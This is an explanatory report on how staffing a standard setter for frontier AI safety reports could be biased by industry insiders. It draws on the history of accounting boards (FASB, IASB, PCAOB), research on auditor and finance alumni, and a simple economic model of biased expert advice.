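# Expertise Capture in Staffing a Standard Setter for Frontier AI Reporting

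## Why a standard setter needs insiders, and how they can bias it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety reports with many of their new models. These reports, usually titled system cards or model cards, describe what dangerous things a model can do, how the company tested for them and what safeguards it added. Much of each report consists of results from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Each developer largely decides for itself how to present these results. A standard setter would take over that decision by specifying what a report must contain and how to measure the contents. It would not write or check the reports.

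A standard setter for frontier AI reporting needs members who understand the tests, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers or used to. The rules they write may favour the developers even if nobody intends it. Accounting has had a similar problem for fifty years, because its standard setters and overseers recruit from the large audit firms and lose people to them.

### Who does what

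Financial reporting separates four jobs. A company's managers prepare the accounts. An independent auditor checks them, and for most large listed companies that auditor is one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). A standard setter writes the rules for the accounts. In the United States this is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), and in many other countries it is the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). An overseer inspects the auditors. In the United States this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

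NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of a report on AI accountability by a US Commerce Department agency, describes how the law connects these jobs. Since 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, has treated the standards set by FASB, a private non-profit, as authoritative, but it keeps the power to set accounting standards itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to register audit firms, write standards for how they audit, inspect their work and discipline them. A standard setter for AI safety reports would be a counterpart of FASB, which tells companies what to report, rather than of the PCAOB, which tells auditors how to check it.

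Frontier AI reporting has report writers and some checkers. Outside testing organisations and government institutes evaluate some models, though they do not vouch for whole reports as an auditor does for accounts. The rules are less developed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found no widely used standard for documenting tests of dangerous capabilities and proposed 28 non-binding criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The European Union has gone further with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it must submit a model report before release and update it as risks evolve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, and they describe themselves as having experience in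 industry, academia and policymaking. But the Code is a voluntary way of complying with part of the EU's AI Act, and drafting one text is a smaller job than maintaining a standard for decades.

| Job | US financial reporting | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes the report | The company | The developer |
| Checks the report | An independent auditor | Outside evaluators and government institutes, for some models and some tests |
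| Sets the rules for the report | FASB | No permanent body; voluntary texts |
| Inspects the checkers | PCAOB | Missing |

Several organisations that sent comments to NTIA wanted an audit oversight board for AI to fill the gap in the last row. PwC, which earns money from the financial reporting system, recommended that system as the "gold standard". NTIA was less enthusiastic, saying that the structure has critics and has proved "relatively effective".

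An AI standard setter would face technical decisions, such as which tests to disclose, and small differences in wording matter. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports that give results only for models with their safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody gets around them. They also point to OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company converted a multiple-choice biology benchmark to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who does not know the details cannot compare the scores with anyone else's.

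Another decision concerns elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to draw a capability out of a model through prompts, tools or extra training. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers did not try very hard. STREAM asks developers to describe their elicitation "in sufficient detail". Somebody has to decide what is sufficient, and the people best placed to do so have run such tests and seen how elicitation changes the scores.

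A standard setter also has to judge when a report has gone out of date. The EU Code calls for model reports to cover material changes in the risk landscape. Whether a new tool or another round of training counts as material depends on how much such changes usually shift test results, and developers hold the best records of that.

The drafting of STREAM shows how early a standard setter can come to depend on insiders. The team wanted to avoid adding much work for company safety teams, so it asked leading AI companies and outside evaluators for feedback on the burden and adjusted the text. It also wanted to avoid requiring companies to disclose hazardous or proprietary information. It therefore consulted people familiar with biological testing at the major companies, among others, and adapted or removed criteria that reviewers flagged as sensitive. These steps were sensible, and nothing suggests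 that any reviewer abused them. Still, an outsider would struggle to tell a criterion that might expose dangerous information from one that would merely be awkward for a company.

### What expertise capture is

Expertise capture occurs when rules favour the regulated industry because the people competent to write them learned their trade there, depend on the industry for information or expect to work for it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that rules for advanced technology may favour private companies, because writing the rules often requires expertise from the frontier and those companies often occupy it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises the same concern about policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and turn to dominant technology companies for help.

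The better-known term, regulatory capture, is narrower because it requires intent by the industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that is consistently directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They think people diagnose capture far too readily, so they set a demanding test. Anyone who claims capture should give a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Under expertise capture, a reporting rule can favour the labs even if no lab asked for anything. The rest of the test still applies, since a rule that developers like may simply be a good rule.

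Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. Weak capture seems more likely for a reporting standard, because a standard that requires somewhat too little would probably still improve on what each developer would choose to report on its own.

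Bribery and lobbying are different things. A bribe buys a decision. A lobbyist argues for a client from outside, and the listener can discount the argument accordingly. In expertise capture the tilt sits in the rule-writer's own judgement, so there is no payment to uncover and no declared advocate to discount. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, draws a similar line when he separates influence through social relationships and status from bribery, and also from the supply of useful information to an agency. (Dependence on information does belong to expertise capture, so the two ideas overlap without coinciding.)

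Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts mentioned open channels most often, with agenda-setting coming up in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. Information management came up in nine, and cultural capture through status in seven. These counts are weak evidence of each channel's strength, and people notice a lobbyist more easily than a shared way of thinking.

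### Four routes

Past employment can bias people through loyalty and habits of thought. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they identify with, look up to, or know socially. He draws on experiments, including one in which Swiss army officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though platoons were assigned at random. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper that models incentives for AI regulators, extends the concern to AI because people qualified to work in the industry often also have the qualifications and network for a job at the regulator, which can lead to group-think about what the risks are. Among testers, habit may matter more than loyalty. Someone who spent years squeezing evaluations into the two weeks before a launch could come to see two weeks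 as the normal length for one.

The prospect of a future job can bias people through self-interest, including people who have never worked in the industry, such as an academic who hopes to work at a lab. Large numbers of people sometimes move between an industry and the bodies that regulate it, a flow known as the revolving door. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, though the figure does not show that any of them had treated a future employer leniently.

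A board would depend on industry for information even if its members had never worked there and never would. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a report on financial regulation, treats this dependence as inherent, because firms know more than their regulators, who cannot do their work without the firms. It adds that it is hard to judge objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that capture can occur without corruption, since regulators who know much less than the firms find it hard not to defer to them. Too much information can also lead to capture. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on "information capture", in which interest groups flood an agency with complex submissions that it must by law consider. Outsourcing regulation does not remove the need for expertise.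 *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license private regulators for AI, concedes that governments would still need more technical expertise of their own to oversee those regulators.

Secondment is the temporary loan of an employee to another body, with a right or expectation of return. It supplies the most current knowledge, but it also combines the other routes to bias in one person. A secondee from a lab arrives with the lab's habits, knows who will decide her next promotion and can call her old colleagues when she needs data, so she can favour the lab without being asked to. FASB rules out secondment for its board members by requiring them to cut ties with former employers.

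The routes to bias need different remedies. For example, a cooling-off period, during which people who leave a post may not take certain jobs, weakens a future employer's influence but does nothing to reduce a board's need for data.

It is hard to trace a particular rule to any of these causes. Kwak opens with an example from the 1990s, when a customer was suing Citibank over credit card late fees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main US regulator of national banks, proposed to define such fees as "interest", which meant that only the law of the state that housed the bank's card business applied. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, so the banks won a dispute over a definition, much like those that fill a standard setter's agenda. Yet one could argue that sparing banks from fifty sets of fee limits lowers the cost of credit, and Kwak allows that the agency may simply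 have read the statute that way. He accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

### How much bias is worth accepting

A board could exclude everyone with industry ties, but it would lose expertise. Economists have a simple model for weighing that loss against bias. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what a biased expert will tell a decision-maker. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) examines when the decision-maker should let the expert decide. The version below comes from *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000), which was written with financial advisers in mind.

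Suppose a board must decide how much a model has to change before its developer must publish a new safety report. The options range from 0 (any change at all) to 1 (only an entirely new model). An outsider considers every value on this scale equally likely to be the right threshold, *x*. If the board chooses *a*, the loss is (*a* − *x*)², so an error twice as large causes four times the loss.

An outsider does best by choosing the middle, 1/2. The outsider's average loss is then the mean of (1/2 − *x*)² over the scale, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. An insider knows *x* exactly but wants the threshold higher by *b*, the bias. The insider therefore chooses *x* + *b*, and the loss is always *b*². The insider is the better choice when *b*² is below 1/12, which means *b* is below 1/(2√3), or about 0.29. That is a large bias, more than a quarter of the scale. The insider's loss is 0.04 at *b*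 = 0.2, about half the outsider's, and 0.16 at *b* = 0.4, nearly twice the outsider's.

The board could also keep the decision and ask the insider for advice. Sobel and Crawford showed that the advice will then be coarse. If the board took a precise figure at face value, the insider would overstate it, so the board won't trust a precise figure. The insider can credibly say only something like "low" or "high". With *b* = 0.2, the insider can credibly report only whether *x* is below or above 0.1, and the board chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.05 or 0.55. (The dividing line is at 0.1 because an insider who knows that *x* is exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is equally far from both choices.) The average loss is 0.061, which is lower than if the board ignored the insider but higher than if it let the insider decide. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the insider can't credibly report anything about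 *x*. Oddly, the model implies that when *b* is between 0.25 and 0.29, the board should still let the insider decide, even though the insider's advice is worthless.

Ottaviani describes another arrangement, in which the insider chooses freely up to a ceiling of 1 − *b*. This always improves on free choice and keeps the insider useful until *b* reaches 0.5, but whoever sets the ceiling has to know *b*.

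| Who decides | Average loss, *b* = 0.2 | Average loss, *b* = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Outsider, after asking the insider | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Insider, free to choose | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Insider, under a ceiling of 1 − *b* | 0.029 | 0.075 |

The figure of 0.29 assumes an outsider who knows nothing. Dessein's general result is that delegating is better unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the delegator's own uncertainty. If outsiders have already narrowed the right threshold down to half of the scale, their loss falls to 1/48, about 0.021, and the break-even bias falls to 0.14. The insider with *b* = 0.2 is then no longer worth having. So the bias a standard setter should accept depends on how much people outside the industry know, which can change.

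The model treats the expert's bias, *b*, as known, but a board that recruits from a lab can only guess at it. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) makes the bias uncertain and finds that consulting the expert can then be better than delegating, contrary to Dessein. The model also includes only one expert. Several experts with different leanings might correct one another, though probably not if they all trained at the same three companies. Finally, the model lets knowledge and bias vary independently, but the same years at a lab produce both, and both may fade after the person leaves.

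The squared loss leaves out two further things. It treats rules that are too lax and too strict by the same amount as equally bad, which is doubtful when the report concerns help with biological weapons. It also ignores whether errors all run in the same direction. Over twenty rules, an ignorant board would err sometimes towards the developers and sometimes against them, while the insider would err towards them every time, and the public might forgive the ignorant board more easily. There also seems to be no published estimate of *b* for people who test AI models. Researchers have had something to measure at accounting boards, which publish their members' careers and many of their votes.

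## Audit firm alumni on accounting boards, and their effect on the rules

In the 1960s, the Accounting Principles Board (APB), a committee of the auditors' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), wrote American accounting rules. Its members served part-time and kept their jobs at the firms and companies that had to apply the rules. The largest audit firms, then known as the Big Eight, all had partners on the board.

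This arrangement gave the board current knowledge but also an obvious conflict of interest. A partner who voted for an unpopular rule might have to work the next day with a client who hated it. *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury, 2014) describes intense lobbying by US corporations between 1968 and 1970, when the APB proposed to restrict their choice of methods for mergers and goodwill. Critics also thought the board was slow and its standards too full of compromises, according to *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (Chakravarthy, 2014), a dissertation on the APB's successor.

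The AICPA set up a study group under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner. The Wheat report of 1972 recommended a smaller board of full-time, salaried members who would cut ties with their former employers, and a separate foundation to appoint them. FASB opened on that plan in 1973, under the Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF). It was only a partial break in personnel, since four of the first seven members in Chakravarthy's list came from audit firms, and two of those four had sat on the APB.

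Suspicion of the big audit firms' influence continued after FASB made its members work full-time. *The Accounting Establishment*, a 1976 report by the staff of a Senate subcommittee led by Lee Metcalf, alleged that the Big Eight dominated standard setting. Much of its argument was that the big firms dominated the AICPA, which had a large say in who ran FAF, which in turn chose the board. The staff wanted the federal government to write the standards itself. That did not happen, but in 1977 FAF dropped a requirement that four of the board's seven members come from public accounting practice.

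Control over appointments took longer to shift. For decades a few sponsoring organisations, among them the AICPA and the associations of finance executives and financial analysts, elected FAF's trustees, who in turn elected FASB's members. Chakravarthy describes how changes in 1987, 2002 and 2008 gradually reduced the sponsors' power, until the trustees chose their own successors. This limits the audit firms' influence over appointments, but he points out that a majority of trustees with a particular agenda could also pass it on indefinitely.

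The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) followed a similar path about thirty years later. Its predecessor relied on part-time delegations, mostly from national accountancy bodies. In 2001 the IASB took over with fourteen members, twelve of them full-time. Its first constitution reserved at least five seats for people with a background in auditing, three for preparers (the companies that produce accounts), three for users of accounts such as investors, and one for an academic. A later revision replaced these quotas with a general instruction to the trustees to seek a mix of experience.

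### Seats, terms and borrowed staff

FASB today has seven full-time members, who can serve up to two five-year terms. IASB members serve initial terms of up to five years, which the trustees can renew. Both boards require full-time members to give up their previous jobs, and the IASB's constitution explicitly rules out secondments and any right to return to an employer. An audit partner must therefore give up the partnership before joining either board full-time.

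Cutting ties with an audit firm ends a board member's income from the firm and any guarantee of returning to it. It doesn't undo twenty years of training, and a member whose term ends at 55 may well want another job. Long terms help with the second problem because they delay the job search for most of a member's tenure.

The severance rules also don't cover everyone who works on the standards. Both boards borrow staff from audit firms. FASB calls them practice fellows, and they usually come mid-career for about two years. Fellows don't vote, but they research the issues and help draft the papers the board works from, and they have a firm to go back to. The studies below count only board members, so they would miss any influence through the staff.

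Chakravarthy lists the background and voting record of every FASB member up to August 2012, with the backgrounds taken from official biographies. The table totals his entries. "Auditor" includes people from audit firms of any size.

| Background | Joined 1973–85 | Joined 1986–2011 | Votes cast | Share of votes against the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor | 9 | 9 | 609 | 12% |
| Preparer | 3 | 8 | 296 | 12% |
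| User | 1 | 5 | 161 | 8% |
| Academic | 1 | 4 | 211 | 14% |
| Government | 2 | 1 | 117 | 15% |
| All members | 16 | 27 | 1,394 | 12% |

Auditors made up more than half of the early appointments to the FASB but only a third of the later ones. In August 2012 the board had two auditors, two preparers, two users and an academic. Audit firm alumni have continued to hold the chair more often than not. All of the first six chairs except Leslie Seidman came from audit firms, and the next two, Russell Golden and Richard Jones, had made their careers at Deloitte and EY. The IASB's chairs have had more varied backgrounds. The first, David Tweedie, had been a partner at KPMG; the second, Hans Hoogervorst, was a politician and markets regulator; and the third, Andreas Barckow, had been a partner at Deloitte before he ran the German standard setter.

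Many auditors had also worked with FASB before joining its board. Of the nine who joined from 1986 onwards, eight had already worked with a standard setter, as staff or on advisory bodies and committees. It is therefore hard to say whether their firms or their standard-setting work had done more to shape their views by the time they joined.

### What audit firms want from a standard

Detecting a tilt towards the audit firms requires knowing what the firms want. Clients pay auditors, which gives auditors a reason to want what their clients want. But auditors may also have to defend a client's accounts in court if the accounts turn out to be wrong, and this could give the firms quite different preferences.

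Researchers have approached the question through the trade-off between "reliability" and "relevance", which FASB treated as the two primary qualities of useful accounting information. Suppose a company bought a building for $10 million thirty years ago. The purchase price is reliable because it is easy to verify from the contract, but an investor can learn little from it about what the building is worth now. An estimate of the building's current market value, known as fair value, is more relevant but easier to get wrong. FASB acknowledged that people often disagree about which quality should take priority.

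Allen and Ramanna (2013) quantified these ideas in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*. When FASB proposes a standard, it publishes an exposure draft, and interested parties send in comment letters. Allen and Ramanna collected 908 letters about 149 exposure drafts issued from 1973 to 2007. The letters came from the largest audit firms, which they call the Big N and whose number fell from eight to four over the period. A program searched each letter for words containing "reliab" and "relevan". A research assistant who did not know the study's purpose then checked whether the firm meant that the draft would make accounts less reliable, or more relevant.

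The score depends on how early in the letter the firm makes the point:

score = 1 − (position of the first such mention ÷ length of the letter, both in words)

A 2,000-word letter scores 0.9 if it first complains about reliability at the 200th word, 0.05 if it does so at the 1,900th, and 0 if it never does. The assumption is that people put their main worries first, which seems fair because comment letters usually open with the key issues. Allen and Ramanna checked a random sample of 54 letters by hand and disagreed with the score in five cases. In all five, the firm had made the point in other words, so the method missed some complaints in the sample but did not count any that weren't there. Most letters score 0, and the average is 0.07 for lost reliability and 0.04 for added relevance.

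A firm's complaints depend partly on the draft and partly on the firm's own interests. Allen and colleagues tried to separate the two by using the judgments of two research assistants, with over thirty years of combined experience in finance and accounting, on whether each draft would reduce reliability. They then examined when audit firms became more or less likely to complain about drafts that the assistants also thought would reduce reliability. The comparison covered 737 letters on 127 drafts from 1973 to 2006.

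Fear of lawsuits and regulators affected how much the firms complained about lost reliability. They complained more when the previous twelve months had brought more civil cases against them or more SEC enforcement action over accounting and auditing. A rise of one standard deviation in lawsuits was associated with a rise of 1.61 standard deviations in the complaint score, and the same rise in SEC action with a rise of 1.86. These effects are surprisingly large, and their exact sizes deserve some caution because the model gives every year its own baseline and slope, so the estimates rest on differences between drafts that FASB issued in the same year.

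Changes in the law support the same conclusion, though. Until 1982, auditors were liable for negligence mainly to parties they had contracts with. Court rulings in 1983 extended this liability to people who might reasonably have relied on the accounts. Rulings and statutes narrowed it again from 1992, and scrutiny increased after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. The firms' sensitivity to lost reliability rose, fell and rose again along with these changes. It also grew as the number of big firms shrank, perhaps because each remaining firm was a more visible target.

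Allen and colleagues found no evidence that audit firms lobbied for the flexibility that clients tend to like. Among other tests, they checked whether firms that specialised in an industry went easier on standards for that industry. They also used the total number of letters about a draft as a sign of how much clients cared. The firms were more worried about reliability when a draft attracted more letters, the opposite of what lobbying for clients would predict. However, the researchers could not code the clients' own letters, which number in the tens of thousands, so they do not rule out client influence.

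The firms were generally cautious, but they complained less than one would expect about drafts that extended fair value, even where the research assistants saw a loss of reliability. Allen and colleagues suggest that the firms backed FASB's main project in the hope of getting their way on other matters. More mundane explanations are also possible. Auditing standards make managers responsible for fair-value estimates, which lowers the auditor's risk, and some large clients are banks and asset managers that wanted fair value anyway. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers make no causal claims.

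A board member who still favoured her old audit firm's interests would probably prefer rules that are easy to verify and to defend in court. Investors might welcome some of those rules. This bias would be fairly mild compared with writing loose rules for the companies that pay the audit firms.

### What members' backgrounds predict

Allen and Ramanna tested whether former auditors push standards in that direction. For 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners, they recorded length of service, the industry of the most recent employer and any political affiliation, which they inferred from campaign donations for FASB members. For each exposure draft, they averaged these characteristics across everyone then on FASB, and did the same for the SEC's commissioners. Then they checked which averages predicted the scores from the comment letters.

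They expected boards with more former auditors to propose standards that protected reliability, even if this reduced relevance somewhat. They expected the reverse from people who had worked in investment banking or investment management, because those industries use accounts to value companies.

As predicted, when the share of FASB members from finance was one standard deviation higher, the scores for lost reliability and added relevance were higher by about 74% and 73% of their respective averages. The share of SEC commissioners from finance was also associated with lost reliability, but not with added relevance. These percentages represent small absolute differences. For lost reliability, 74% of the average of 0.07 is about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1 where scores for individual letters have a standard deviation of 0.22.

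For auditors there was nothing. The share of former auditors on FASB predicted neither score. (For the SEC there was nothing to test, since only one of the 41 commissioners had come from an audit firm.)

Allen and Ramanna found no statistically significant effect of former auditors on the rules, but their evidence is also compatible with a modest effect. Former auditors made up about 40% of the board on average, and the researchers see no trend in that share between 1973 and 2007. If most boards have a similar number of auditors, comparing boards is not very informative about what auditors do. The null result is also fragile. The researchers repeated their analysis 39 times, leaving out a different FASB member each time. Leaving out either of two members, one from auditing and one from finance, sometimes made the auditor effect statistically significant in the direction they had predicted.

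The finance result held in the same exercise, and also with the chair given double weight and with only years of economic growth included. It held again when the two experienced research assistants rated the drafts in place of the audit firms. But the assistants scored relevance by counting the ways a draft used fair value, so that version of the test really shows that boards with more finance people proposed more fair-value accounting. Longer service on FASB or the SEC was associated with drafts that reduced reliability, and more Democratic donors on FASB with drafts that protected it, but both effects disappeared once the model included every characteristic together.

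The scores may reflect the audit firms' politics, since the firms' complaints vary with their interests. Allen and colleagues report that the firms objected less to drafts that reduced reliability when more finance people sat on FASB, so the scores may understate the loss of reliability under those boards.

Timing is a more serious problem. FASB had no members from finance until about the mid-1990s, and they made up just under 30% of the board by 2007. The test therefore comes close to comparing FASB before and after the mid-1990s, and much else changed over those years, including the size of the financial industry. Leaving out one member at a time cannot remove a trend that all the finance members share. Allen and Ramanna accept that the growth of finance could have put its veterans on the board. They cannot tell whether the members' own beliefs shaped the standards or whether outside interests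 chose members who already held those beliefs.

### Like-minded members

Chakravarthy examines that choice of members, starting from an old argument about how to measure profit. Suppose a company pays in December for an advertising campaign that should bring in sales next year. On the revenue-and-expense view, accountants should match costs with the sales they produce, which is a reason to carry the cost into next year. On the asset-and-liability view, they should first work out what the company owns and owes on 31 December, and profit is the change over the year in the difference between the two. If the campaign has not left the company with an asset, the cost reduces this year's profit. The asset-and-liability view leads more naturally to fair value.

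FASB finished its conceptual framework, a set of guiding principles, in December 1985. Observers at the time thought it leaned only slightly towards the asset-and-liability view, which was unpopular. One study had found that people preferred the alternative by more than eleven to one. Yet by 1998 a FASB publication described the matter as beyond doubt. Chakravarthy theorizes that an early reading of a vague document became self-reinforcing because reopening it would have been difficult, and that FAF then chose members who agreed with that reading.

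He compared members' votes with the published positions of organisations that represented their backgrounds, such as the AICPA for auditors and the associations of finance executives and management accountants for preparers. He graded each organisation's comment letter from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour), in steps of 0.25, and matched 762 votes on 152 standards to these grades.

Members appointed after the framework were more likely to agree with one another and less likely to agree with their sponsors. In the matched votes, opposition on the board fell from 18.5% among earlier members to 10.1% among later ones, while opposition from the sponsors rose from 21.2% to 30.7%. Opposition was highest among preparers' associations, where it rose from 24% to 43%. The reasons for dissent on the board also changed. Of the eighteen votes later members cast against standards that used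 fair value, eleven came from members who wanted more fair value and only three from members who wanted less.

Chakravarthy has some evidence that the board became uniform because new members arrived in agreement, rather than because they gradually absorbed the board's prevailing view. Three members from the earlier period stayed on after 1985, and they dissented more than before, in 10 of 41 votes compared with 17 of 110. Their newer colleagues dissented in only 12 of 124 votes on the same standards. In the later period, boards whose members had served longer also dissented more.

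He also found that ten future board members had signed comment letters for the sponsors. The six who joined FASB after 1985 had signed more favourable letters than their peers. On standards that leaned towards the asset-and-liability view, the odds of a favourable letter were about five and a half times as high. That last figure is weak evidence because it rests on 16 letters from five people, one of whom signed nine.

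This is a rival explanation to loyalty. If members voted for their old industries, one would expect their votes to follow the industries' stated positions, but the gap between the two widened. However, the AICPA is an imperfect stand-in for the big firms, and Chakravarthy's main measure of agreement ignores who voted which way, because it compares only the total number of votes in favour with the total support among sponsors. In his example of a pension standard, three of six matched members voted in favour and the sponsors' positions added up to 2.5 out of 6, which gives an agreement score of 0.92 out of 1. The score would be the same whether the former auditors had voted with the AICPA or against it, so the measure could miss a shared loyalty among auditors.

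The simple counts in the table above also give no sign of former auditors forming a bloc that regularly broke with the rest of the board. Former auditors voted against 12% of standards, the same rate as all other members combined. Among members who joined by 1985, the auditors dissented slightly more often than the rest (19% versus 16%), and among later members they dissented less often (5% versus 9%). These counts don't show which standards the former auditors opposed.

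Chakravarthy sees signs that the later, more like-minded board finished important standards faster, and its standards may be more consistent with each other. He also raises the risk of groupthink. For an AI standard setter, the finding suggests considering candidates' views as well as their job titles. A board with seats for former lab staff, academics and government testers could still consist of seven people with the same opinion on, say, how well a benchmark score indicates danger.

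### How far the evidence carries

None of these studies can show that a member's career caused a particular rule. FAF chose members in private, not at random, and Chakravarthy does not know whom else it considered. Supporters of the losing view may have turned down the job to avoid spending years in a minority. Chakravarthy also cannot rule out that the US savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s both created pressure for fair value and brought finance people onto the board. Boards change slowly, so thirty-five years include few that differed much from one another. All the studies start from published drafts, so they miss any earlier lobbying.

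A better test would compare members who voted on the same standard, so that differences between periods don't affect the result, and would focus on standards where their former employers had the most at stake. Even then, a certain way of thinking might lead people both to join audit firms and to vote in certain ways.

Former auditors are an imperfect comparison for former lab employees, because audit firms check reports and frontier developers write them. The nearest equivalent is a former company finance executive, or "preparer". FASB had eleven preparers among its members up to 2012. They became more common on the board over the same decades that preparers' associations grew less happy with its standards, so having alumni there did not obviously get companies the rules they wanted.

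That is only mildly reassuring for frontier AI reporting, where a board member loyal to a former employer would have more opportunity to favor it. FASB's preparers came from a few of the thousands of companies that use its standards, and a typical rule would have made little difference to any one former employer in particular. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. A rule on how to report elicitation could be easy for one of them to follow and awkward for another, and a board member might well know which.

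### Seats for investors

Company accounts are largely for investors, but investors have held few of FASB's seats. Chakravarthy classes only six of the 43 members on his list as users of accounts, and he includes in that category anyone who fits none of his other groups. A campaign in 2020 and 2021 called for more investor seats on the board.

The research gives that demand some support, and more seats for investors would probably change the rules. Allen and Ramanna could firmly tie only one kind of background, a career in finance, to the content of standards, and the shift was towards relevance, which people who value companies tend to want. In Chakravarthy's data, the users' organisations, mainly the CFA Institute, were also the only group that grew happier with FASB, opposing 15% of the matched standards in the later period.

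It is less clear whether the public would gain. The finance category in Allen and Ramanna's data includes investment bankers, who help companies sell securities, as well as the fund managers who buy them. They note that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch were all enthusiastic about fair-value rules for mergers, which earn investment banks large fees. A board that replaces audit partners with bankers exchanges one industry's habits for another's. It also has to decide whether members should represent particular groups. The Wheat report wanted members who had cut their ties, so appointing a member to speak for investors is a step back towards the APB.

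## Overseers hired from audit firms and by them

FASB members vote on rules that apply to thousands of companies, and anyone can read the rules and see how each member voted. Inspectors at the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, deal with one audit firm at a time. They pick some of the firm's audits, read the workpapers (the auditors' record of what they checked) and decide whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. If not, the audit has a deficiency. An inspector can do a former or future employer a favour by leaving a problem out of her notes, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice. Enforcement staff, who decide whether to bring a case against a particular firm, are in a similar position.

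Former inspectors also know which audits the PCAOB tends to pick, what its inspectors ask and what paperwork satisfies them. An audit firm that hires them can use that knowledge to do better audits, or just to do better in inspections.

### Where the PCAOB finds its people

The law reserves two of the five seats on the PCAOB's governing board for accountants. James Doty, a former chair, objected that this put the profession "one vote away from domination", according to *Captured*, part of an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group. Doty thought the board could get its accounting expertise from its staff. The accountants' seats need not go to Big Four alumni. In 2015 Jeanette Franzel, a former government auditor, held one, and Jay Hanson, who had spent three decades at a smaller firm, held the other.

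When the board relies on its staff for expertise, it is still relying on many people who came from the Big Four. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* reports that a LinkedIn search in November 2019 found more than 340 people who listed the PCAOB as their current employer and a Big Four firm as a previous one. That was just over 40% of the 838 staff the PCAOB had budgeted for that year.

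This is a rough estimate. POGO could count only people whose profiles it could find and open, so the true number may be higher. Some profiles may have been out of date, and the budgeted headcount may differ from the actual one. The 838 presumably also included people who did not work on inspections, in which case the share among inspectors was higher.

POGO also found more than 160 people at the Big Four who had once worked at the PCAOB. Among current employees who had moved directly between the PCAOB and a Big Four firm, in either direction, half had profiles showing a gap of two months or less between the two jobs.

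POGO suggests that these ties could help explain weak enforcement. It counted 808 defective audits by the Big Four in sixteen years of inspection reports, but only 18 enforcement actions against the firms or their employees. The gap is large, but many deficiencies may not deserve a penalty, and there is no similar overseer with fewer audit-firm alumni to compare with the PCAOB. Martin Baumann, who became the PCAOB's chief auditor after 33 years at PwC, asked POGO who else the board could hire "but people who were trained in accounting and trained in auditing".

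### What a firm gains by hiring an inspector

*The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera, 2022) examines when audit firms hire PCAOB employees and what happens afterwards. According to *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, the UNC Kenan-Flagler business school's account of an earlier version, the researchers used LinkedIn to identify 104 people who had held inspection-related jobs at the PCAOB and then taken senior positions at one of the 11 largest audit firms. They compared these moves with the results of 2,361 PCAOB inspections.

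Audit firms tended to hire people from the PCAOB after bad inspection reports. When a firm had 16.2 deficiencies instead of 9.2 (one standard deviation more), it hired about two people from the PCAOB over the next 18 months, rather than the typical one. Firms that hired more of them also had fewer deficiencies in later inspections.

The new recruits could have improved the firms' audits, taught the firms how to satisfy inspectors, or supplied confidential information about upcoming inspections. Hendricks and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations in several ways.

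One test used the timing of the fall in deficiencies. Stolen inspection plans are most useful right away, because they go out of date, whereas retraining a firm's auditors takes time. Deficiencies fell in the year after the hiring rather than the same year, which the researchers took as a sign of legitimate expertise.

They also looked at people who moved to audit firms from FASB. These recruits knew a lot about accounting but had no special knowledge of inspections. Firms did not hire more of them after bad inspection reports, and hiring them was not associated with better inspection results. The benefit to firms seemed to be specific to hiring from the PCAOB.

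Finally, they looked at the quality of the audits themselves. In the published paper, Hendricks and colleagues found no significant association between the number of PCAOB employees a firm hired and improvement in its audit quality. They conclude that former PCAOB staff know how to perform and document audit work in a way that satisfies reviewers, which need not make the clients' accounts more reliable. (UNC's more cheerful headline dates from 2019, before the published result.)

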